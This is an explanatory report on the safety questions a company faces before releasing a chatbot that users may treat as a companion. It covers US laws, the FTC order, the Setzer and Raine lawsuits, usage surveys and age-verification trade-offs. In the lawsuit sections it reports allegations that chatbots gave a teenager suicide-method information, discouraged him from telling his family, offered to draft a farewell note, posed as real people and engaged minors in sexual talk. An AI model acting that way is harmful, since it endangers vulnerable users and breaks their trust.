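# Safety questions to answer before releasing a chatbot that users may treat as a companion

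## What companion chatbots are and why they are questioned before release

A companion chatbot is a program that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. It answers in ordinary language, keeps some record of what the user has told it, and often has a name and a personality. Companies sell some of these programs, such as Replika and Character.AI, as friends or partners. Others, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are general assistants that people first use for homework or office work, though some come to treat them as confidants. Most of the safety questions are the same for both kinds because they depend far more on how people use the program than on how the company advertises it.

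Those questions became pressing after two American teenagers died by suicide, one in 2024 after months of conversation with Character.AI characters and one in 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. Lawsuits followed, then a federal inquiry and more than a dozen state laws. Much of the argument since has been about what companies checked and decided before release.

### How the product is put together

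A companion chatbot is built on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next and then trained further to answer people usefully. The operator, the company that makes the chatbot available to users, may have trained this model itself or may rent it from another company. The operator adds the chatbot's name, its shared history with the user and its memory of earlier conversations, none of which the model has on its own.

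When a user sends a message to a typical product, an input filter checks it first. This filter is usually a classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories such as "possible suicide risk". The operator decides whether each category triggers a block, a hotline number, or nothing. The operator's software then assembles one long text for the model. It contains, in order, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), a description of the character the model is to play, facts or summaries from earlier conversations (the persistent memory), the recent part of the current conversation, and the new message. The model writes a reply that continues this text. An output filter checks the reply before the user sees it, and the software may save something from the exchange for next time.

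The model works only from what it learned in training and what is in that assembled text. Suppose the memory system stored the user's nickname and favourite band on Tuesday but not her remark that she wanted to die. On Wednesday the chatbot will greet her by nickname and chat about the band. The fault is in the design of the memory system, not in the model. Its designers either chose to keep preferences and drop warnings, or never considered what it should keep.

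This is why the operator's choices matter so much. Two companies might rent the same model. One might instruct it to teach algebra and refer users with personal troubles to a trusted adult, and give it no memory between sessions. The other might cast it as a devoted girlfriend who never steps out of character, store everything users confide, and send a phone notification when a user has been away for a day. The second company would learn very little about its product from a safety test of the model alone. The model still matters, because a strong tendency to flatter and agree makes a careful system prompt less effective, and a new version from the supplier can change how a character behaves even if the operator has edited nothing.

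On some platforms, users also write the characters, so the operator releases personalities that its staff did not write. The *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, required companies to explain whether they or their users determine a character's profile and style, which outside firm supplied the model, and which system prompts, filters and user data shape the 25 most popular characters in each age group. The order also counted messages sent through another channel to bring a user back as part of the chatbot's output, so the phone notification in the example above is part of the product.

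### A legal definition that can reach general assistants

California passed the best-known law on these products, Senate Bill 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), in October 2025. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by showing human-like features or being able to sustain a relationship over multiple interactions.

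The important word in the definition is "capable". A program can meet the definition regardless of what the company intended, how it markets the program, or what share of users want a friend. A general assistant that talks warmly and remembers a user's quarrel with a sister last week plausibly fits.

The California Legislature made three narrow exceptions. The first covers a bot used *only* for customer service, a business's own operations, technical assistance and similar work. An assistant that both writes spreadsheet formulas and discusses break-ups would be hard to fit under this exception. The second covers video-game characters that stick to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. The third covers stand-alone voice speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor produce output likely to stir emotion in the user. Press coverage at the signing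 treated the law as broad. *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* (Rowe, 2025) listed OpenAI among the companies affected, along with Character AI and Replika.

An operator could still contest that reading, since the act does not define "social needs". But that argument may help little outside California. According to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use wider language that covers any bot that simulates human conversation and interaction, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses. The FTC's definition is wider still and includes programs that offer educational advice or entertainment.

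Adding a feature can change whether SB 243 applies to a chatbot. A homework helper without memory may fall outside the law, but adding persistent memory and a friendlier voice may well bring it under the law, even though the product team thinks of the change as a convenience.

### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its founders and Google in federal court. Garcia alleged that over about ten months her son had grown deeply attached to a character modelled on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. She also alleged that characters had drawn him into sexual conversations and posed as real people, in one case a therapist, and that the last messages he received urged him to "come home".

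Character.AI expressed its condolences and announced new safety measures. In court, it argued that the US Constitution's free speech protections covered what its characters wrote. Google said it had neither built nor managed the app. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go forward. She declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she allowed product-liability claims about the app's design. Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for users under 18 that November.

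Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit, together with others from families of minors. No jury weighed the evidence, so neither Garcia's allegations nor the companies' defence has been proven in court. The New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*, a committee report from early 2026, cited the settlements as a reason for legislating.

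Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August. They say Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in the autumn of 2024 and within months was confiding suicidal thoughts to it. They allege that the chatbot gave him information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family see his distress, and offered to help write a farewell note. They later also alleged that OpenAI had relaxed its rules for conversations about self-harm before his death.

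OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer to the court, the company argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and bypassed its protections, that he had struggled with suicidal thoughts long before he used the product, and that ChatGPT had directed him towards help more than 100 times. On the day of the suit, it had publicly conceded that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. If the figure of 100 is right, it does little to support the company's defence, because it means ChatGPT repeatedly detected the danger and still continued the conversation.

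The Raine suit is still open. At the start of 2026, a San Francisco judge joined it with similar cases so one court could handle them together. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 cases, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13. By 1 December, the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The newest plaintiff is the father of a 15-year-old in Lebanon who, like Adam Raine, first used ChatGPT for schoolwork.

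Much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The Raines claim strict product liability, under which a maker is liable for harm caused by a defect even if it was not careless. They argue, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI replies, Focal News reported, that ChatGPT is a service, which would mean strict product liability does not apply. If the families win this point, the court will closely examine how the company designed ChatGPT, what alternatives it had, and what it knew at release.

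### The Federal Trade Commission's order

In September 2025, between the Raine suit and the signing of SB 243, the FTC ordered seven companies to report on their chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta (which owns Instagram), OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commissioners voted 3–0 to use the agency's section 6(b) power, which lets it conduct broad studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose. Each company had 45 days to answer under oath for the period since the start of 2022. The order did not accuse any company of wrongdoing or set a standard.

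The FTC's questions are unusually concrete. It asked whom each product was aimed at and what the company had told app stores about suitable ages. It asked how the company checked users' ages, which other methods it had rejected and why, and what happened when a user's messages suggested that the user was a minor. It also asked how the company had decided what sexual content to allow, how it had trained the chatbot to follow that decision, and how often such content reached minors.

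The order's engagement questions required companies to report monthly revenue by age group, describe any feature meant to make chats longer or more frequent, and give the minutes users spend per day at the median, 75th and 95th percentiles. Asking for percentiles is sensible because an average can look harmless even when one user in twenty spends most of the evening with the chatbot. The order also covered testing before and after launch, including the job title and expertise of whoever approved each version.

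The FTC appears to have published no findings from the study by early December 2026. Any report may be less revealing than the questions, because the FTC promised to publish confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form.

Other official actions have overtaken it and are easy to confuse with it. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported in September 2026 on a separate investigation of possible harm to consumers, and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, described the FTC's demands for documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. Eight states have gone further. On 14 October 2026, their attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states accuse the company of breaking consumer-protection law by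 hurting children and deceiving adults, according to Levy (2026) in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

### From questions to duties

State legislatures, meanwhile, turned many of the same questions into obligations. The main American steps, with their status in early December 2026, are these:

- May 2025, New York: Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first state rules for companion chatbots, as Pluribus News reported. They are in force.
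- 13 October 2025, California, SB 243: in force since 1 January 2026, with yearly reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027.
- 1 September 2026, the count of twelve states: Tobey and colleagues found laws in force in New York, California and Hawaii. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington start in 2027.
- 10 September 2026, California, SB 1119: signed, with duties to assess risks to minors before release from 1 July 2027, according to the bill record at CalMatters (2026).
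- 28 October 2026, New York, S9051B: signed, and in force from 1 January 2027. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, noted how little time that leaves companies to prepare.

Other jurisdictions have reached similar products by different routes:

- European Union: the AI Act of 2024 is a general law with no chapter on companions. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit a person's age or disability to distort behaviour in seriously harmful ways, and it set August 2026 as the start of a duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.
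- China: in December 2025 the internet regulator published draft measures written specifically for human-like interactive AI, with provisions on emotional dependence, minors and users in crisis.
- Australia: industry codes registered under the Online Safety Act in September 2025, with effect from March 2026, require companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm material from minors.

SB 243 mostly governs what an operator does while people are using the chatbot, but the later SB 1119 applies before a new or substantially modified chatbot becomes available. It requires a written risk assessment and independent audits, so operators in California will soon have to be able to show their answers to safety questions.

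Taken together, the lawsuits, the FTC's order and the new statutes leave a team with eight questions to settle before release:

1. Who will use the product, and which of those users are minors?
2. What should change when the user is a minor?
3. What must the chatbot never say, and to whom?
4. Does the product make users dependent on it?
5. How will it recognise a user at risk of suicide or self-harm?
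6. What will it do then?
7. How can the team test whole conversations, and not only single replies, before the public has them?
8. Who decides that the product is fit for release, and on what evidence?

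## Who will use the product and which users are children

Who will use this chatbot, and which of those people are under 18? An adequate answer consists mostly of numbers. It includes estimates of how many users will fall in each age band, how many will come for company or comfort, and how many of those are likely to be lonely or unwell. It also covers how the operator will identify minors, how often that method will mistake children for adults and adults for children, and what will happen to users whose age can't be established. A clause in the terms of use requiring users to be at least 18 provides none of this information.

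### How many people use chatbots, and how many want company

About half of American adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter do so every day, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February. Most users want information or help with work. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), which breaks down the same survey, found that 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so 4% is about 11 million people. Adults under 30 are twice as likely as adults overall to say they get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

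A British figure is much higher. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that around a third of respondents had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. This may not mean that Britons are three times as likely to use chatbots this way, because the results of such surveys depend heavily on what the question counts as support.

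Surveys of young people show this even more clearly, with estimates from 12% to 72%. In a Pew survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, 64% used chatbots, Courthouse News reported. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 16% had used them for casual conversation, and Pew put the share who had used them for emotional support or advice at 12%. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, which is about 32% of all the children. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students of the same ages. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots for schoolwork and also used them either as companions or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use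 AI chatbots* (2026). The 72% figure, from Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), includes any teenager who had tried an AI companion even once, and ChatGPT or Claude counted if someone used them that way. Only about one in three teenagers in that survey had used a companion for social interaction or relationships, according to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*.

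The wording of a survey question affects which users it counts. A 15-year-old boy in Texas told NPR that he was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. JED's question about stress would count him, but he might well answer no to Pew's question about emotional support. A safety team should plan around the broader figures, because a conversation that starts with a chemistry test can move on to something worse. The narrower figures better indicate how many users treat the chatbot as a confidant.

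Lonely children are more likely than others to discuss feelings or personal problems with AI. Common Sense Media found that 45% of AI users who felt lonely often or sometimes had done this, against 31% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely. The gap was about the same between children who found it hard to make friends (48%) and those who did not find it hard at all (31%).

Similarly, students who turned to AI when upset reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. JED's head of research, Kayla Anderson, told NPR that the data cannot show which came first. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina who did not work on the survey, said preliminary evidence from other researchers suggests that the link may run both ways. The direction of the link matters a great deal for the question of dependence but less here, because whatever the direction,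 people who come to a chatbot for comfort are more likely to be in trouble than the general population.

The evidence on adults with mental illness is more indirect. JCOTS cites an American Psychological Association survey in which 35% of psychologists said they had patients who used a chatbot as an additional mental health professional, but this figure does not show what share of patients do so.

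### The audience a team wants and the one it gets

The most popular chatbots have a minimum age of 13. Nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used one anyway, including 36% of 9-year-olds, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). An earlier survey in March by the institute's parent organization, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, found 58%. The later figure is probably lower because that survey asked only about use in free time.

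Some of these children were never asked their age. Common Sense Media points out that anyone can use ChatGPT without an account. A date-of-birth box at registration therefore cannot stop a child who does not register.

Marketing also affects who uses the product. According to Common Sense Media, in mid-2025 some companion platforms said they were for adults but relied on users to report their own age, while others, including Character.AI, openly marketed to children as young as 13. Parents can set a child's phone to block apps above a chosen age rating, so a company that gives its app a low app-store rating makes it available to more children, whatever its terms of use. People can also come to use a general assistant as a companion without any marketing, as Adam Raine did.

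A chatbot's audience depends partly on its characters. A flirtatious cartoon classmate and a retired ship's captain would probably attract different users, even if both ran on the same model behind the same filters. On a platform where users write the characters, the mix of users can shift within weeks without any decision by the operator. The FTC asked companies about their 25 most popular characters in each age group, and a team could usefully check the same thing for its own product every month.

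Before release, a team has no users to count, so it has to estimate who they will be. It can use figures from similar products and run a small trial in which it asks participants how old they are and why they keep coming back. It should also write down what would prove the estimate wrong. If the plan for an adult product assumes that 2% of users will be minors, the company should decide before launch what it will do if 10% are.

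### Asking for an age and checking the answer

*Self-declaration* is the cheapest method. The user types a date of birth and the operator's software calculates the user's age. The operator learns very little about the user, and a child can get past the check by typing an earlier year. The survey figures for 9- to 12-year-olds are a fair measure of how well this works, though they include children who were never asked their age. An operator can still safely believe a user who claims to be a minor, because few adults have any reason to pretend to be 15.

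An *age signal from the phone or app store* gives the operator a user's age bracket without the chatbot having to ask. California's AB 1043, a 2025 law, requires operating systems and app stores to collect an indication of the user's age. When someone downloads or launches an app, the app must request the signal, and it receives one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. This helps protect privacy because the operator needs no birth date or document. But the bracket is only as accurate as the age information entered during device setup, and a child using a parent's tablet will appear to be an adult.

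ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI 'Companion Chatbot' Regulation* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that the duty to request an age signal seems to cover only apps that people download, not chatbots used in a web browser. The firm advises operators to attach the signal to the user's account, so that a child whom the phone app identified as a minor is also treated as a minor on the website. It adds that an operator with "clear and convincing" information that a user is a different age must go by that information instead of the signal.

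In *face estimation*, the user takes a live selfie and a program estimates their age from it. Faces change gradually, so no program can reliably tell someone a month short of 18 from someone a month past it, and a cautious operator sets the cutoff above 18. Suppose a tool is typically off by three years. Clearing everyone who looks 18 will let in many 16- and 17-year-olds, while clearing only those who look 23 or older will mean asking many 19-year-olds for further proof. Requiring a live picture makes it harder to submit a photograph of somebody else, but an older sibling can still take the selfie for the user. The method also reduces privacy, because the operator or its contractor receives an image of the user's face.

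*Identity documents* are the most exact way to check age, but they also require the most from users. ChatGPT users can prove that they are adults through Persona, an outside verification company. Persona asks for a selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country, according to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. If it receives a document, it reads the date of birth and checks that the selfie matches the photograph, which guards against the use of a borrowed driving licence. It deletes the images within seven days and sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the document. An adult who has no passport or licence cannot pass this check, so an operator should not assume that a user who fails to produce one is a child.

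All four methods share the weakness of establishing a user's age at only one moment. A father who proves his age on Monday and hands the tablet to his ten-year-old on Tuesday has unintentionally bypassed the check.

### Predicting age from behaviour

Behavioural prediction uses a classifier to estimate whether someone is under 18 from how they use an account, without requiring them to submit anything. The classifier can revise its estimate as more evidence comes in, so in principle it could detect a ten-year-old using their father's tablet.

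In January 2026, OpenAI began introducing a system that estimates whether users are under 18. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the main inputs: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. The company's help page also lists general topics of conversation. OpenAI says it applies the under-18 version when it is unsure. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since August, OpenAI has automatically placed anyone who gives an age of 13 to 17, and anyone the system estimates to be under 18, in a restricted version of the chatbot.

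OpenAI's launch statement gave no error rates for its age estimates, but The Decoder, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, wrote that the system had classed about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder put the number of under-18 users at about 100 million a week, which would mean roughly 12 million minors in the adult version. The 12% figure emerged from an internal dispute over a planned "adult mode" with erotic content, which OpenAI then postponed indefinitely. *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* (Keegan) describes warnings inside the company that the age estimates would probably let minors in.

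The 12% average may also include teenagers who gave their real birth date, who are easy to classify because stated age is one of the system's inputs. If it does, the miss rate must be higher, and could be much higher, among teenagers who claimed to be adults, the group that matters most.

In autumn 2026, testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute used ChatGPT accounts registered to adults and sent roughly 1,000 prompts over a week that marked them as young, about the start of puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (Fowler, 2026) reports that no account switched from its adult classification. The testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but the accounts stayed classed as adult, a result also reported in the Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026).

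The test does not measure how often the system misses children among ChatGPT's real users, and a system that relies on patterns over time may need longer than a week. Fowler fairly argues that a week is already a long time for a child to go without the protections. The failure after the testers stated their age is harder to excuse, because the program that writes the replies had the information, and the program that sorts accounts either did not receive it or gave it too little weight. An operator could fix this by switching to the minors' version whenever a user clearly states that they are a minor, until the user shows otherwise. Some adults would trigger the switch while writing fiction and would need a quick way to reverse it. The operator also has a legal reason to adopt this rule, since a log in which its own chatbot discusses life at 13 with a user looks a lot like "clear and convincing"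 information.

The system also mistakes adults for children. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were being put in the teen version and resented having to prove their age to leave it. Complaints like these can't establish how often this happens.

### What one cut-off does to a million users

An age classifier gives each user a score, and the operator chooses the score above which it treats a user as a minor. Suppose a product has 1,000,000 users, 10% of whom are minors, and at the chosen cut-off the classifier correctly identifies 90% of minors and 95% of adults. It misses 10,000 of the 100,000 minors and wrongly flags 45,000 of the 900,000 adults. The minors' version of the product then has 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of its users are adults.

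Moving the cut-off exchanges one error for the other. The first and last rows below use invented rates to show the shape of the trade:

| Cut-off | Minors caught | Adults cleared | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70% | 99% | 30,000 | 9,000 | 11% |
| Middle | 90% | 95% | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| Strict | 98% | 80% | 2,000 | 180,000 | 65% |

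Stricter cut-offs flag more adults for each additional minor they catch. Moving from the lenient cut-off to the middle one catches 20,000 more minors and flags 36,000 more adults, or about two adults per minor. Moving from the middle to the strict one catches 8,000 more minors and flags another 135,000 adults, or about 17 per minor. Whether 17 is too many depends on what happens to the adults. Many people would accept it if the adults lost a flirtatious role-play mode until they took a selfie, but far fewer would if the adults lost the chatbot's memory of two years of conversations.

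The make-up of the audience matters as much as the classifier. If *p* is the share of users who are minors, *c* the share of minors caught, and *f* the share of adults wrongly flagged, then the share of flagged users who are adults is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*]. At the same middle cut-off, if only 2% of users are minors, 73% of those flagged will be adults. A team that has not estimated what share of its users are minors therefore cannot predict how its age check will perform, even if the supplier's error rates are accurate.

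Appeals change the totals again. If 60% of the 45,000 flagged adults verify their age, 27,000 people hand over a selfie or a document, and 18,000 adults stay in the minors' version because they do not care or do not want to share one. If 5% of the 90,000 minors who were caught also get into the adult version with an older sibling's help, the number of minors there rises by 4,500 to 14,500. An error rate measured before appeals therefore understates how many minors end up in the adult version.

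To measure any of this for its own product, an operator needs people whose true ages it knows. Users who have verified their age are a poor sample because most are adults who had a reason to verify it. A paid panel of adults and, with parental consent, teenagers would be better. Some of the teenagers would sign up with a false birth date, as teenage users do.

### What the law assumes when nobody knows the age

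California's SB 243 imposed extra duties on operators that know a user is a minor. ZwillGen observed that the act did not say when an operator counts as knowing. The rule gave companies a reason not to check users' ages, since a company that doesn't check may never know which users are minors.

According to the text at CalMatters, SB 1119 repeals those provisions and, in section 21811, lets the operator either determine each user's age or give every user the protections the act reserves for children. To determine age, the operator may use the AB 1043 signal and, if that does not work, rely on an age determination under a separate provision of the state's Health and Safety Code.

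The second option, treating every user as a child, does not remove the need for age checks entirely. Some of the protections are default settings that only a parent can change, including a two-hour daily limit and switched-off memory. The operator may not relax those settings for anyone until it has "actual knowledge" that the user is not a child, so an adult who wants the chatbot to remember last week's conversation will have to prove their age. The option therefore suits a product whose users will tolerate those limits, such as a tutoring tool, much better than one that sells a lasting relationship.

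Banning minors also does not exempt an operator from section 21811. An operator that admits only adults must still use one of the two routes and publish a description of how it complies.

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (S9051B, 2026) bars operators from offering features it lists as "unsafe", such as claims to feel human emotions, unless they have used a permitted method to determine that the user is not a minor. Adults therefore get the restricted chatbot by default. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

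Until the attorney general's rules on age checks take effect, the act sets its own conditions. The method must reasonably guard against evasion. An operator may take a user's word about their age only if the user claims to be a minor. The operator must offer more than one method, and at least one must either need no government document or keep the user anonymous to the operator. The operator must use the information collected only to check age, and must delete it immediately after the attempted check unless another law requires keeping it.

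California and New York could treat the same adult differently. If a 35-year-old downloads the app on a phone registered to an adult, the phone's signal is normally enough in California to establish that the user is an adult. It may not be enough in New York, because the signal may rest only on what the phone's owner typed, and an adult's own word is not sufficient under the act. Behavioural prediction is also doubtful in New York. A method that leaves 12% of minors in the adult version may not "reasonably guard against circumvention", so it would be risky for an operator to rely on it without guidance.

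### Privacy and free speech

An operator has to examine every user to find the children. In the example above, it scores 900,000 adults to find 100,000 minors, and the companion chatbot conversations it scores may include things people have told no one else. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reported that when OpenAI announced its age-check plans, it called them "a privacy compromise for adults" and "a worthy tradeoff".

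OpenAI says that nobody has to verify their age to keep using the teen version, that Persona deletes the images, and that anyone who does verify is exempt from age prediction afterwards. The exemption leaves users to choose between two intrusions, verification and prediction. Handing the documents to a contractor keeps them away from the company that holds the conversations, which is a real gain, but for up to seven days a thief could still steal them. New York's rule is stricter on paper because it requires immediate deletion, which is hard to reconcile with a seven-day wait or a stored date of birth. But an operator that keeps nothing will find it harder to show an auditor how often its check was wrong.

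The free-speech objection is that adults should not have to identify themselves to have a lawful conversation. Someone who wants to ask about an affair, an illness or an abusive husband may not ask if they have to show a passport first. The objection also applies to minors, because a system that hides difficult subjects from everyone under 18 may hide information that a teenager being beaten at home needs.

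Defenders of the new laws can reply that the rules mostly concern how the chatbot behaves towards the user and leave most subjects open. JCOTS recommends that Virginia take this approach and regulate design features instead of content. SB 1119 states that its limits on what a chatbot may say to a child do not prevent it from giving age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect or bullying. The reply is weaker for New York's S9051B, whose list of unsafe features includes any output framed as the chatbot's personal opinion, because that rule restricts what the chatbot says even though the statute calls it a feature. In Megan Garcia's case, Judge Conway declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. If higher courts disagree, the New York law may be struck down after operators have built age checks to comply with it.

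An operator can reduce the conflict through product design. If it removes a risky feature for all users, a mistake about someone's age does less harm, and the operator has less need to know which users are children. OpenAI's planned adult mode would have had the opposite effect, because an operator has to demand more proof of age from everyone as it adds more content that children should not see.

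## What should change when the user is a minor

Should users under 18 have access at all, and if so, how will their version differ from the adult one? An adequate answer includes a policy for each age group, a list of every setting that differs from the adult version, and who can change each one back. It also covers minors who already use the product and what evidence after launch would lead the operator to conclude that a setting had failed.

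Operators can choose from three policies. They can exclude minors, as Character.AI did with open-ended chat. They can give minors a restricted version, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT for Teens. Or they can build one version that is safe enough for a 13-year-old and give it to everyone, but then adults also lose any feature removed to protect minors.

A team can also apply the single-version policy to one feature at a time. If nobody on the team can defend sending "I miss you" notifications to a lonely 40-year-old, the team can drop them for everyone instead of building a teen setting. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026), a review of 100 studies of young people and AI, similarly argues that protecting the users least able to protect themselves tends to make a system safer for everyone.

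### Why age matters

Teenagers can reason roughly as well as adults when they are calm, but they control their impulses less well when they are upset, excited or among friends. In a study published in 2019, Grace Icenogle and colleagues tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Scores on tasks such as working memory reached adult levels at about 16, while measures of maturity such as impulse control kept improving past 18. In an experiment published in 2005, Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg had people play a driving game alone or with friends. The adolescents took far more risks when their friends were there, while the adults were much less affected.

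A late-night conversation about a break-up calls on impulse control more than working memory, so these findings give some reason to worry even about a 16-year-old who can clearly explain how a chatbot works. Minors are also at the age when many mental illnesses begin. Marco Solmi and colleagues estimated in 2022, from 192 studies, that nearly half of the people who develop a mental disorder do so before they turn 18.

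Another argument is that companions may not teach teenagers some of what they learn from friends. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, interviewed parents and people with a background in developmental psychology. The psychology group pointed out that companions lack the facial expressions and tone of voice that help young people learn to read others. A companion that never takes offence probably also gives a user little practice in making up after a quarrel. Both groups also saw benefits, such as rehearsing a real conversation or learning where social boundaries lie.

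None of the laboratory work tested chatbots. Even Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), which argues for keeping minors off companions altogether, describes the long-term effects on development as unclear. The developmental evidence justifies cautious defaults, but it does not settle whether a 17-year-old should use a companion chatbot at all.

### Shutting minors out

Character.AI announced in late October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It first capped their chat at two hours a day, then lowered the cap over the following weeks and removed the feature on 25 November. The company replaced it with Stories, interactive fiction in which users pick characters and a genre, then choose between plot turns. This format gives them little room to confide in a character. Lowering the cap gradually was a sensible precaution because it gave a teenager who had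 talked to the same character every night for a year about four weeks to get used to losing it.

The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its public notice, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cited high costs, possible litigation liabilities and dealings with regulators. Neither explanation mentions the loss of teenage users. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to state attorneys general, 2.1 million of the company's more than 21 million American accounts belong to minors. That is about a tenth, so losing teenage users probably did not cause the bankruptcy, though the number of accounts does not measure hours of use or revenue.

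Excluding minors does not protect the messages they have already sent. When Character.AI went bankrupt, it still held what minors had written to its characters, and it put its user data up for sale along with the app. Forty-two attorneys general moved to block the sale. On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, backed by an investment firm, as the winning bidder, at more than $32 million. The platform will keep operating, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

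A team that bars minors needs a plan for their stored conversations, including which ones it must preserve for lawsuits. California's SB 1119 will ban the sale of children's personal information gathered through a companion chatbot starting in July 2027. The ban applies to operators that admit children, so a company that has already barred them may not be covered.

The best-known argument for excluding minors comes from Common Sense Media, which worked with a Stanford psychiatric laboratory in early 2025 to test Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companions. Testers easily got past age gates and Character.AI's teen safeguards. They got companions to engage in sexual role-play and give dangerous advice, and the companions routinely claimed to be real and to have feelings. The organization concluded that nobody under 18 should use them.

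Some of those findings describe faults that an operator could fix. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory, said that companies "can build better" and that children should stay away until there are stronger safeguards. The objection that companies design companions to create attachment would still apply with better filters. It applies strongly to a simulated girlfriend and only weakly to a homework assistant, so excluding minors from the former is much easier to defend.

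The main bill in Congress to exclude minors is the GUARD Act, sponsored by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would ban AI companions for minors and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). It does not appear to have become law by early December. Civil-liberties and privacy groups object to its broad language, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. A ban broad enough to cover general assistants would take away homework help as well as companion chatbots.

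Other senators would restrict the product and let minors keep it:

- The SAFE KIDS Act, from John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would set federal rules on child safety, privacy and parental tools, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).
- A bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and prohibit romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

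The House passed a child-safety package in June. Several senators called it "toothless", and a Senate committee later advanced four competing proposals, some of them on chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. An operator can't safely plan around any of these bills yet.

### California's default settings

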